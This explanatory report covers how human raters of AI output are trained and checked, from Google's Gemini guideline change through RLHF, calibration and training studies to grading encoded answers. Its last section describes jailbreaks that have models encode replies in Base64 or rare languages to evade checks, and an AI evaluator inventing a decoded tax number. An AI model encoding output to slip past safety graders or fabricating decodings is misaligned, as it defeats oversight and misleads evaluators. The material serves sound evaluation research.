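# How human raters are trained and checked on content they cannot readily evaluate

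## When is content beyond the person asked to judge it?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. A rater, also called an annotator or evaluator, reads an answer and labels it, scores it, or picks the better of two. Developers use the results to train and test their models. Some of the material is beyond the raters because they can't read it, they never studied the subject, or it is too long to check in the time they have. They usually have to judge it anyway.

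In December 2024, Google changed its rules for raters who are given prompts outside their expertise. The raters assess Google's Gemini AI models through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task under the old guidelines. The new ones read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if a big chunk of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed a special consent form. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives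 the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously skip. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since Google was asking people to rate only what they understood. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether an answer is accurate with respect to the inputs the model received. This is narrower than testing whether an answer about cardiology is correct, because the inputs may be wrong or may not cover the question.

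The reply is partly reasonable, because somebody who knows nothing about hearts can see that a table on a cardiology page is broken. But it does not establish whether the same person can grade the table without judging the cardiology, or whether combining many such ratings corrects individual raters' errors. Most of the evidence on both questions is unfavourable to Google's position.

### What the ratings are for

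Raters produce a few kinds of output. The simplest is a label, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". A score is a number, ideally based on a rubric, meaning written criteria for what earns each score. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a sample scale on which 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A rater who can tell that an answer is clear but not whether it is correct cannot honestly give it a score on that scale. In a pairwise preference, the rater picks the better of two answers and may also indicate how much better it is. Some scales force a choice instead of allowing a tie.

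Preferences matter most for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between its answers and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters see only a small sample of the text, and the reward model's predictions are used in place of their judgments on the rest.

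*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual formula for the middle step:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives each answer to the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If the rater couldn't tell which answer was correct, the reward model learns from whatever else influenced the choice.

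Developers also use ratings to measure finished systems, and Google replied that the Gemini ratings are used this way. Test examples usually get three to five ratings each, with the majority taken as the right answer, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Keeping ratings out of training prevents a system from learning their errors directly, but the errors can still make the measurement inaccurate, and a company with a faulty measurement will presumably improve the wrong things.

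The remaining use of human ratings is to check LLM judges, language models that rate content in place of people. These judges are cheap and fast, but Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that they can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options change order, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss incorrect or unsafe output. To find out whether a particular judge has these faults, someone has to compare its scores with human ones. *EduPanel* (2026), for example, tests a judge of teaching videos against 12 expert raters from universities in Taiwan. If the raters can't tell good content from bad, the comparison can't show whether the judge is accurate.

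### What stands in the rater's way

Sometimes the rater cannot read the content. Base64, a common scheme for writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits, turns "The dose is 5 mg" into VGhlIGRvc2UgaXMgNSBtZw== and "The dose is 50 mg" into VGhlIGRvc2UgaXMgNTAgbWc=. The strings differ only near the end, and a rater without a decoder cannot tell which dose is which. A rater may not even notice coded language, because every word may be plain English to which the writer and the intended reader attach another meaning. Raters can at least recognize when they don't know a foreign language, and employers can test for fluency. For *MENLO* (2025), a project that evaluates how native-like models sound in 47 languages, the outside vendor made every contributor pass a fluency test in the language they would rate.

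A rater given an unreadable string can judge little more than whether the user asked for an encoded reply, whether the length is plausible, and whether the readable text around it makes sense.

In other cases the rater can read every word but lacks the knowledge to judge the content. Examples are the cardiology question, a legal answer that cites a real statute which a court has since struck down, and a proof in which line seven does not follow from line six. A lay rater, one without training in the subject, can check more in these cases, such as whether the answer addresses the question, follows the layout the user asked for, and is consistent. If one paragraph gives the dose as 5 mg and another as 50 mg for the same patient, the rater can see that something is wrong without medical training. But passing these checks does not make an answer correct, since one that gives 50 mg throughout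 is consistent and may still be dangerous.

Some work is beyond raters only because they lack the time to check it properly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, online workers with web access checked single sentences from Gemini's answers at a rate of about 25 an hour. At that pace, a report of 500 sentences takes 20 hours. If five of the sentences are false and the rater has time to check only 20, picked at random, the chance of missing all five is about 81%. A large program is harder to check, because parts that each look fine may fail in combination. The rater can run it, try some inputs and read whatever looks riskiest, which gives real evidence about the parts covered but very little about the rest. Paid raters also often have less time than they would like. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that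 sharply cut the time per task while overruns went unpaid.

These difficulties have different remedies. A decoder or translator makes content readable but doesn't supply missing knowledge, and extra hours help with a long report but won't give a lay rater a cardiologist's knowledge. One item can also present several difficulties. Once an encrypted chemistry protocol has been decoded, the rater still needs to know chemistry to judge it.

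Some projects ask people to judge only what they can evaluate. The raters in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored relevance and fluency separately, using only the visible text. The instructions barred search engines and AI assistants and told raters not to force a winner between equal answers. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates models that write Russian, divides the work by criterion. Panels for science, programming and question answering judge, for example, whether a solution or its units are correct. Applicants first had to take an exam and match reference answers at a rate of 0.7. The Gemini instruction does nearly the opposite, leaving a specialist question with whoever receives it.

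### Why fluent text gets the benefit of the doubt

Telling raters to "rate the parts you understand" assumes that they can keep the parts separate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested a similar assumption on an earlier generation of models. One group of online workers marked answers for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic and getting facts wrong. Another group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated that refusals lowered the overall score the most and factual errors lowered it much less, so an answer could be wrong and still score well.

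The raters were not obviously careless. When the researchers slipped in answers that the model had written for a different prompt, raters scored these lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so a bad impression on one criterion had affected their ratings on another.

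An assertive tone can also make raters miss factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority, then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The online workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew when the text was assertive. When the text was cautious, the workers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers reported fewer. The researchers admit that their own labels are hardly neutral, and they think that precise instructions, examples and a knowledgeable group of raters could reduce the effect. However, the tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which raters could check without specialist knowledge.

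Raters may be tempted to judge a paragraph by its fluency because they can see at once whether it is well written, while finding out whether it is true may take half an hour. This shortcut often works with human writers, since people who write clearly and confidently about surgery have frequently studied it. But a language model can produce the same prose whether or not the content is right, so fluency is a much less useful sign of accuracy when raters have little else to go on.

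### Errors that more raters will not fix

Google's other defence was that it uses the ratings in aggregate. This helps with random errors, such as misclicks, lapses from tiredness and guesses on borderline cases, which mostly cancel out over enough ratings. But when many raters err in the same direction because they hold the same false belief or were misled by the same confident paragraph, adding more such raters makes the wrong answer look more certain.

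In the sentence-checking study by Jain and colleagues, single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. As a rough comparison, a majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent and every sentence were equally hard. The actual gain was much smaller, so the raters evidently made many of the same errors.

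Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four out of five sentences, but only 15% of the time on the fifth, because it sounds true but isn't. Individually, they average 75%. A majority vote of five raters gets nearly all of the easy sentences right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and using fifty raters would not improve it.

Errors that raters share do less harm to a comparison if they raise both systems' scores equally, but they do a lot of harm if one system merely writes more confidently.

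All these percentages depend on a reference standard, the judgement or answer that researchers treat as correct when they score others. For the sentences, the standard came from other people, whom the study describes as high-quality human raters. Where those raters were wrong, a majority that got the sentence right is counted as wrong, so some of the apparent shared error may come from errors in the standard. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, a Hindustan Times column, makes the general point that five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree and all be incorrect. It also describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen would apply too late. Someone has to decide what the answer was for before either reviewer can be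 judged wrong.

A gold item is an item with a known answer that an employer mixes into the work to test raters. The misplaced answers in the 2023 experiment served as gold items, but they caught only inattention, since raters who passed almost every one still missed factual errors. To test for harder errors, someone must either know the correct answers or plant the errors. In *EduPanel*, the experts saw the AI judge's scores and reasons in a second round, and the researchers had secretly moved some of those scores by at least two points. It is less clear whether a rater who spots a planted error would also spot a natural one.

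"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Rater calibration is getting people to apply the same criteria in the same way, usually by having them score shared examples and discuss their differences. In the typical six-week data contract that Lambert describes, the first weeks go partly to this, and buyers can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated rater is 80% sure of each of a set of answers, about 80% of them should turn out correct. A team can have good rater calibration but poor confidence calibration if its members all score alike and are 90% sure of judgements that are right 60% of the time.

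## How are raters trained, and what does training improve?

Calibration is one part of rater training. A full programme starts with written guidelines and worked examples. Raters then score a small pilot set on their own, meet to discuss their disagreements, and take a test before they begin paid work. Supervisors later check some of the output and retrain raters whose standards have shifted.

Projects often skip some of these steps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reviews how papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators. It counts training as reported if a paper mentions practice rounds, trial tasks, calibration sessions or even earlier experience with the annotation tool. So "trained annotators" can mean people who took a semester-long course or only completed a few practice items.

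Many projects report only how well their raters agreed after training, which doesn't show whether training improved their judgment. To find out, researchers have to compare trained raters with untrained ones, or with the same raters before training, on items with known answers. Some of the most useful comparisons come from staff appraisal, language testing and medicine.

### From the guidelines to paid work

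Guidelines define the labels and set out how to handle borderline cases. For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts break the moderation policies of sites such as YouTube and Reddit into separate rules and apply them to images with text. Under the guidelines, the experts could not assume a harmless purpose without evidence, and had to mark a case "underdetermined" if missing information could change the outcome. The second instruction is especially useful when raters cannot readily evaluate the content, because they can answer honestly instead of guessing.

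Worked examples show raters what the definitions look like in practice. For *GitReq* (2026), a dataset of software quality requirements, seven annotators attended a three-hour session with ten examples of each category. For *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 20 graduate students to rate AI-generated illustrated explanations of school science problems. For each of seven criteria, the raters saw one very good explanation and one with typical faults, such as overlapping parts of a diagram. These examples covered the two ends of the three-point scale (0, 0.5 and 1). The middle is harder to teach, and the raters discussed borderline cases together to agree on how to use it.

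Next, raters score a few items alone. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI model could replace people in rating recorded calls with a customer-support voice agent. Three raters who had never used the product independently scored the same five calls on eight criteria. They then met with a moderator, went through their disagreements criterion by criterion, and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. The rubric's wording stayed the same and the interpretations went only into informal notes, so a rater who joined later might have struggled to learn them.

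When raters score alone before discussing their answers, trainers can see who misunderstood what. The *GitReq* annotators instead labelled 200 texts together under supervision before labelling any alone. This probably helps annotators reach a shared interpretation faster, but someone who would have been wrong alone can go along with the group. Lu and colleagues chose pilot cases to cover the distinctions they expected to cause trouble, had their experts label them independently, and then went over the disagreements with an adjudicator, the person who settles disputes. They left these cases, which the experts had already discussed, out of their agreement figures.

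A meeting works well when raters disagree about the rubric. If one rater takes points off "clarity" for a robotic but intelligible voice and another doesn't, either convention will do as long as everyone follows it. A meeting is riskier when raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a proof is valid, because the one rater who noticed an error may give way to two confident colleagues, and the team will then agree on the wrong answer.

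Many projects then set a test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed research on protecting AI systems that look up documents before answering. Their 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before classifying the papers. The coordinators report that all 32 passed, with scores from 95% to 98%, but readers cannot check this because the individual results are confidential. The result is surprising because even if every annotator's true accuracy had been 97%, two or three would on average have failed by chance.

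On the papers themselves, the annotators agreed well about the survey's main question, which was what each paper had measured. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. But it was only 0.55 on whether a paper's evidence concerned copyright and ownership or a neighbouring goal. A 95% pass mark allows five errors, and a candidate could make all of them on the same difficult kind of judgement.

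Shorter tests separate people less reliably. *SafeTutors* (2026), which evaluates the safety of AI tutors, required its undergraduate and doctoral-level raters to get at least eight items right on ten-item tests. If the questions are yes-or-no, a rater who guesses will pass such a test about 5% of the time, one who is right on 70% of items will pass 38% of the time, and one who is right on 90% will pass about 93% of the time.

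Tests can also improve a project's ratings by selecting better raters, without teaching them anything. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gave 787 online candidates 20 samples that experts had already scored, and kept the 167 who passed. Those 167 may already have been good raters before they saw the guidelines. *ORCA* (2026), which tests how well AI models translate data-science code from one programming library to another, checked candidates' understanding more thoroughly. After a quiz and a hands-on workshop, candidates had to translate sample code, write tests for it and explain their reasoning, which can reveal when someone got the right answer for the wrong reason. Senior reviewers spot-checked the results.

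Raters' judgements can drift once the paid work begins. A mediocre answer may look good after a hundred terrible ones, and a tired rater may stop checking details. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), where annotators judge videos, supervisors inspect a random 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected judgements are wrong, a different annotator relabels the whole batch. Relabelling corrects the data but doesn't by itself teach the original annotator to avoid the same mistakes.

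In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labeled the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. They had to reach a kappa of at least 0.65 before starting. Annotators who did poorly on gold items during the live work had to stop, retrain on the kind of comment they had gotten wrong, and qualify again.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* checks for rater drift without an answer key. It repeats 5% of the samples to see whether raters give the same scores twice, and it drops raters whose scores stop correlating with everyone else's. However, a rater who has misread the rubric in the same way from the start will pass the first check, and the only rater who is right may fail the second.

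### Severity and discrimination

A rater who rejects more answers after training may be better at finding bad ones, or just more willing to reject answers in general. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, where operators had to tell aircraft from noise.

The theory assumes that each item gives the rater some impression of how bad it is. Bad items seem worse on average, but some good items seem worse than some bad ones. The rater flags everything above a personal cutoff. Severity is how low that cutoff is, so a severe rater flags even items that seem only slightly bad. Discrimination is how far apart the good and bad items are in the rater's impressions.

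Researchers can estimate both from two percentages. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good items that the rater flags.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and c is the position of the cutoff, which is lower for more severe raters. The formulas assume that the impressions of good and bad items both follow bell curves with the same spread. A rater who flags good and bad items equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how strict they are.

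Suppose raters flag 60% of bad items and 50% of good ones. They hold a calibration meeting, decide they have been too lenient, and afterwards flag 80% of bad items and 72% of good ones.

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged (H) | 60% | 80% |
| Good items flagged (F) | 50% | 72% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Cutoff (c) | −0.13 | −0.71 |

The raters now catch a third more of the bad items, but d′ has barely changed because they also reject many more good items. A supervisor who checked only the bad items would miss the second change. The share of correct judgements falls from 55% to 54% if half of all items are bad, and from 51% to 33% if only one in ten is.

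Agreement still rises. If half the items are bad and two of these raters judge them independently, they give the same verdict on 51% of items before the meeting and 64% after it, only because both now flag most items. Kappa stays close to zero because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance at those flagging rates. If the raters had learned something about the content at the meeting, they might have flagged 80% of bad items and 30% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

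A calibration meeting may not even make raters equally severe. The three raters of the customer-support calls scored 209 recordings after their meeting. One gave an average of 3.74 out of 5 for the clarity of the agent's speech while another gave 4.85, and the gap on audio clarity was similar. Alpha, an agreement statistic related to kappa, stayed between −0.15 and 0.08 on all eight criteria. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to a ceiling effect, in which most calls deserved high scores and left little variation for the raters to agree about.

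This explanation works for some criteria, such as the handling of accents, where the average score was 4.88 and all three raters were within a point of each other on 88.5% of recordings. It fits others less well. The raters were that close on only about half of the recordings for speech clarity, and on 18% for the sound quality of interruptions, where the average was a middling 3.20 and scores had plenty of room to vary.

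The same raters were very good at hearing crude damage. The researchers distorted some recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound wave, and didn't tell the raters which ones. The raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight altered clips. But their clarity rankings hardly correlated on the 152 ordinary conversations (0.07, against 0.47 when the altered recordings were included). Perhaps ordinary conversations differ too little in clarity for anyone to rank them. Either way, these raters would have had an excellent d′ on a test made only of such obvious defects, but that score would have been a poor guide to how they would do on normal work.

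### Warning raters about errors, or showing them the standard

Employers trained people to rate others' work long before anyone needed ratings of AI output, and psychologists have compared several training methods. One method, rater-error training, warns raters about common faults such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every score. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the raters who marked misplaced answers as less factual showed something like a halo effect.

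Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, found that raters who had received the warnings showed less halo and leniency but were also less accurate, probably because the training taught them what a set of scores should look like. An employee who is good at everything should get high scores on everything, but a rater who has learned to distrust that pattern will mark something down. A team that tells its raters they are passing too many answers risks a similar loss of accuracy.

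Frame-of-reference training focuses on the standard raters should apply. The trainer defines each dimension of performance and describes what poor, average and excellent work looks like on it. Trainees then rate a recorded or written example. The trainer reveals and explains the scores experts gave it, so trainees quickly learn where they went wrong and why before the group moves on to the next example.

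Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, pooled the research on four kinds of training and found that this kind improved accuracy the most, by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater Training Revisited*, drew on many more studies and found a smaller average of about 0.50. (Psychologists write this effect size as d, but it compares two groups of raters and differs from d′.) An effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones, a worthwhile gain from a fairly short course.

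The gain may not carry over to material that raters don't understand. Much of this research took place in laboratories, often with students who rated short recordings soon after the training. Anybody can see whether a manager on a video interrupts a subordinate. The trainees needed to learn how much an interruption should count against the manager, which a trainer can teach in an afternoon. If raters cannot follow a proof, ten examples of good and bad proofs, each with an expert's score, may teach them what graders look for, but probably won't make the proof's steps any easier to check.

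Research on essay marking shows more clearly what training changes in individual raters. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, Weigle (1998) studied 16 essay markers for an English placement exam at UCLA, eight experienced and eight new. They marked overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training, and a statistical model estimated each marker's severity and consistency. Before training, the new markers were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were closer and most markers were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

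For many purposes consistency is the more valuable gain. If one marker is reliably half a point harsher than the rest, the exam board can estimate the difference and add it back. It can't correct the scores of a marker who is harsh on one essay and generous on the next for no reason. But all 16 markers took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from having already marked a batch of essays.

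### Learning to spot machine-written text

Telling human writing from machine writing is a convenient task for studying training because the researchers know where every text came from. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers to do this with stories, news articles and recipes. When the machine text came from GPT-3, then a leading language model, untrained workers were right about half the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

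The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups. One group read detailed instructions on what to look for. A second practised on a few texts, learned after each whether they had been right, and read an explanation. A third saw human and machine versions side by side. The best group reached 55% accuracy, and the improvement was not statistically significant across the three kinds of text. For a rater who favours neither answer, 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, no better than the raters in the worked example.

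Four years later, some people could identify AI-generated text very well. For *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 300 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five frequent users of language models judged each article, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. People who seldom used such tools did little better than chance. The frequent users pointed to overused words and formulaic structure, as well as subtler qualities such as formality and a lack of originality. They still did well when the researchers told a model to sound more human.

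Practice probably explains much of this. Frequent users know that a model wrote the replies they request, so they get a kind of feedback without a trainer. Each reply is an example with a known answer, and they may read thousands.

But the comparison with 2021 is imperfect because the texts and models were different, and the later models may have had more recognizable habits. No one randomly assigned people to spend months with ChatGPT, and those who choose to may be unusually attentive to style. The skill is also narrow, since recognizing that a model wrote a paragraph about heart drugs doesn't help a rater judge whether the dose in it is right.

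### Reading lung scans with constant feedback

The most encouraging result comes from medical images. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, asked users of a phone app to classify short ultrasound clips as showing no B-lines, separate B-lines, or merged B-lines. B-lines are bright vertical streaks that can mean fluid in the lungs. Six specialists had already classified 393 clips. The researchers used 195 of these to train the users, who got feedback as they worked and could win rewards for doing well, and kept the other 198 for the final comparison.

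Over eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions. The researchers filtered these by the users' past performance and took a majority vote. The crowd's vote matched the specialists' joint verdict on 87.9% of the test clips, while individual specialists matched it on 85.0% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison favoured the specialists, since each of them had a vote in the joint verdict. When the researchers excluded that vote, the crowd's agreement with the verdict was 87.4% and the specialists' average was 80.8%.

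The study doesn't show that the average user learned to read scans as well as a specialist. It compared a filtered crowd with single experts and had no group that worked without feedback, so selection and voting may explain much of the crowd's performance. Some users may also have already had medical training.

A project could separate learning from selection with little extra work by giving a random half of its new recruits the qualifying test before training and the other half the same test afterwards. If d′ differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to the training, because nobody would have left yet and nobody would have seen the test before.

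### When practice helps

The ultrasound users practised a lot, got prompt feedback based on known answers, and had to find a sign visible on the screen to anyone who knew what to look for. The workers who practised with feedback in 2021 had only a few attempts, and GPT-3's text may have contained little for them to notice.

Long practice doesn't help much if there is no clear answer to learn from. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to classify sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. The students did homework, practised in pairs and discussed difficult examples in class, but had no time for rounds of comparing and revising their labels. Their agreement was still not high. None of them was a native English speaker,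 which may have contributed, and without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much the course helped.

Sometimes the disagreement may be legitimate. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked annotators to find tweets that make an argument but leave out a premise or the conclusion. The annotators completed a screening task, a guided reading of the guidelines and a training batch, and then worked for four months. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.516. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the disagreement partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to real differences in how people fill in what a writer left unsaid. If they are right, more training could raise agreement further only by persuading everyone to adopt the same reading, which wouldn't make that reading correct.

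Training doesn't always produce agreement, even when a fault is easy to see. The students who rated illustrated explanations got extra coaching on diagram layout and visual consistency because these criteria were the most subjective. Bi and colleagues report an alpha above 0.60 across the criteria in a pilot on five explanations, and they gave more feedback to raters who differed too much from the group. In the main evaluation of 30 explanations, alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence but only 0.32 for layout and 0.30 for visual consistency. Anyone can see that two labels overlap, but the raters apparently never settled how much overlap should lower a score by half a point, and they could learn from the feedback only that they differed from their colleagues.

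Raters often cannot see the faults in specialist content. A citation of a statute that a court has struck down looks like any other citation, and practice at reading citations will not help a rater spot it. But a trainer can teach a procedure, such as looking up every statute in a legal database and noting whether it is still in force. A lay rater can learn this in an hour and will then catch errors that are otherwise easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. The procedure takes several minutes per citation and finds only the kind of error it was designed to find.

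## How do raters judge text that is encoded or deliberately obscured?

A rater has to decode encoded text before judging it, and can go wrong at either step. A rater may label a message about a heart drug "harmless" because they can't decode it, or because they decode it but don't know that the dose it gives is ten times too high. A supervisor can't tell from the label alone whether the rater needed help with the decoding or with the pharmacology.

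Encoded text comes up mostly in safety testing. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, and some ask the model to encode its answer. Raters then have to decide how much that answer would help someone with bad intentions.

### Decoding first, then grading

Many researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. One team claimed that translating requests into a less common language worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Souly and Lu's team hired five people to imagine they were the malicious user and grade each answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (as helpful as a competent model could be). The median grade became the reference standard for each of 1,361 answers.

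The instructions pointed raters to a decoding website and explained that a long incomprehensible string was probably a failed attempt at encoding. Raters were to penalize such a string heavily, because the user couldn't get the information from it either. They also had to watch for subtle factual errors and check factual statements with Google Search. They could realistically do this because the researchers had picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

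The penalty makes sense when the model has produced gibberish. But a rater who copies only part of an encoded string, or doesn't recognize the encoding, also sees gibberish and will penalize the answer for the rater's own mistake. The published guidelines have no separate label for text that the rater failed to decode. Taking the median of the five raters' scores won't correct the mistake if three of them make it.

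Still, trying to read the answers, even imperfectly, was far better than not reading them. Souly and colleagues compared the raters with an automated check that only looked for refusal phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores averaged 0.48 higher than the raters'.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used language models for both steps in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One model read the original prompt, decided whether the answer was likely to need decoding, and wrote decoding instructions. Another used those instructions to rewrite the answer in plain English without seeing the prompt. A grader then compared this version with a list of key points that unrestricted models usually included, and a final check tested whether it answered the original question.

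The decoder did not see the prompt, so it had less opportunity to turn a garbled answer into what the user asked for. Its instructions also prohibited adding, removing or correcting anything. If a message gives a dose of 50 mg and the decoder changes it to the usual 5 mg, the grader will credit the message with the correct dose. The decoder had no software tools, so it could still make decoding mistakes.

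Automated evaluators sometimes guess what encoded text says instead of decoding it. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a named person's tax number in Base64. The model replied with a string that decodes to "Aladdin:open sesame". One evaluator reported that it decoded to "123456789", which looked like a tax number. Others treated the string as containing the real number, or counted any encoded reply as a leak. One gave the correct label, "no disclosure", but only on the grounds that an encoded number didn't count as disclosed.

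A human rater could easily make the same mistake, since a request for a tax number in code, followed by a coded reply, looks like a leak. The example doesn't show how often such guesses happen, because the researchers picked it to illustrate the problem and several of the evaluators were small models.

Nakka and colleagues built an evaluator that can use ordinary decoding programs and other tools, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 350 exchanges. It matched the human labels 81% of the time with one underlying model and 85% with a stronger one, while the best single AI judge reached 80%. These figures are weak evidence about decoding in particular, because the system used its decoders only on the encoded replies.

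### Errors that mostly go one way

Suppose raters decode 90% of items, judge decoded text correctly 90% of the time, and mark whatever they can't decode as harmless. Out of 1,000 harmful items, they decode 900 and recognize 810 as harmful. They miss the other 190, or 19%, including 100 that they couldn't decode. Out of 1,000 harmless items, they decode 900 and wrongly flag 90, or 9%. They label the 100 they couldn't decode correctly, but only because they mark all such items as harmless.

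The result depends heavily on what raters do when decoding fails:

| Label for undecoded items | Harmful items called harmless | Harmless items called harmful | Items left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | 19% | 9% | 0% |
| "Harmful" | 9% | 19% | 0% |
| "Could not decode" | 9% | 9% | 10% |

Overall accuracy can hide raters' failure to decode some items. Suppose one item in twenty is harmful and raters correctly judge 90% of the items they decode. Raters who decode everything are then right 90% of the time. Raters who fail to decode a tenth of the items and mark those as harmless are right 90.5% of the time, so they look slightly better.

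Failures to decode also look like leniency. In the signal detection terms used for rater training, raters who decode everything have a d′ of 2.56 and a cutoff of 0. If they mark the items they don't decode as harmless, d′ falls to 2.22 and the cutoff rises to 0.23. A supervisor might tell everyone to be stricter, but this wouldn't recover any of the harmful items that nobody had decoded.

The example assumes that harmful and harmless items are equally hard to decode. This may be too optimistic, since people with something to hide have more reason to obscure it well. If one item in five is harmful, and raters decode 70% of the harmful items and 95% of the harmless ones, they still decode 90% of all items but now miss 37% of the harmful ones.

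The simplest remedy is a "could not decode" label, as long as someone else then deals with those items. Text that decodes to nonsense needs a separate label, because the fault is in the model's answer. Raters may also use "could not decode" to avoid difficult work, so an employer would want to look into anyone who uses it far more often than colleagues with similar material.

Employers can test decoding separately from judgment by using encoded strings as gold items and asking raters to write down both the text they recovered and their judgment of it. Some strings should follow an alarming request but decode to something harmless, as the tax-number reply did. Others should decode to nothing. A rater who guesses from the request will then write down text that isn't there. Employers can test judgment by giving the same raters other items in plain text.

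As another safeguard, a second person or program can decode the item without seeing the first result. If each fails on a random 10% of items, both fail on 1%, and the share of harmful items that raters miss falls from 19% to about 11%. In practice, both may fail on an unusual encoding, and two language models may make the same wrong guess. It therefore makes sense for at least one of the two to be an ordinary decoding program where one exists.

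### Words that outsiders misread

No program can reliably decode language whose meaning depends on who is speaking and to whom. When programs misjudge dialect, they often flag harmless text as insulting. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores text for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Its developers had trained it on text that online workers labelled.

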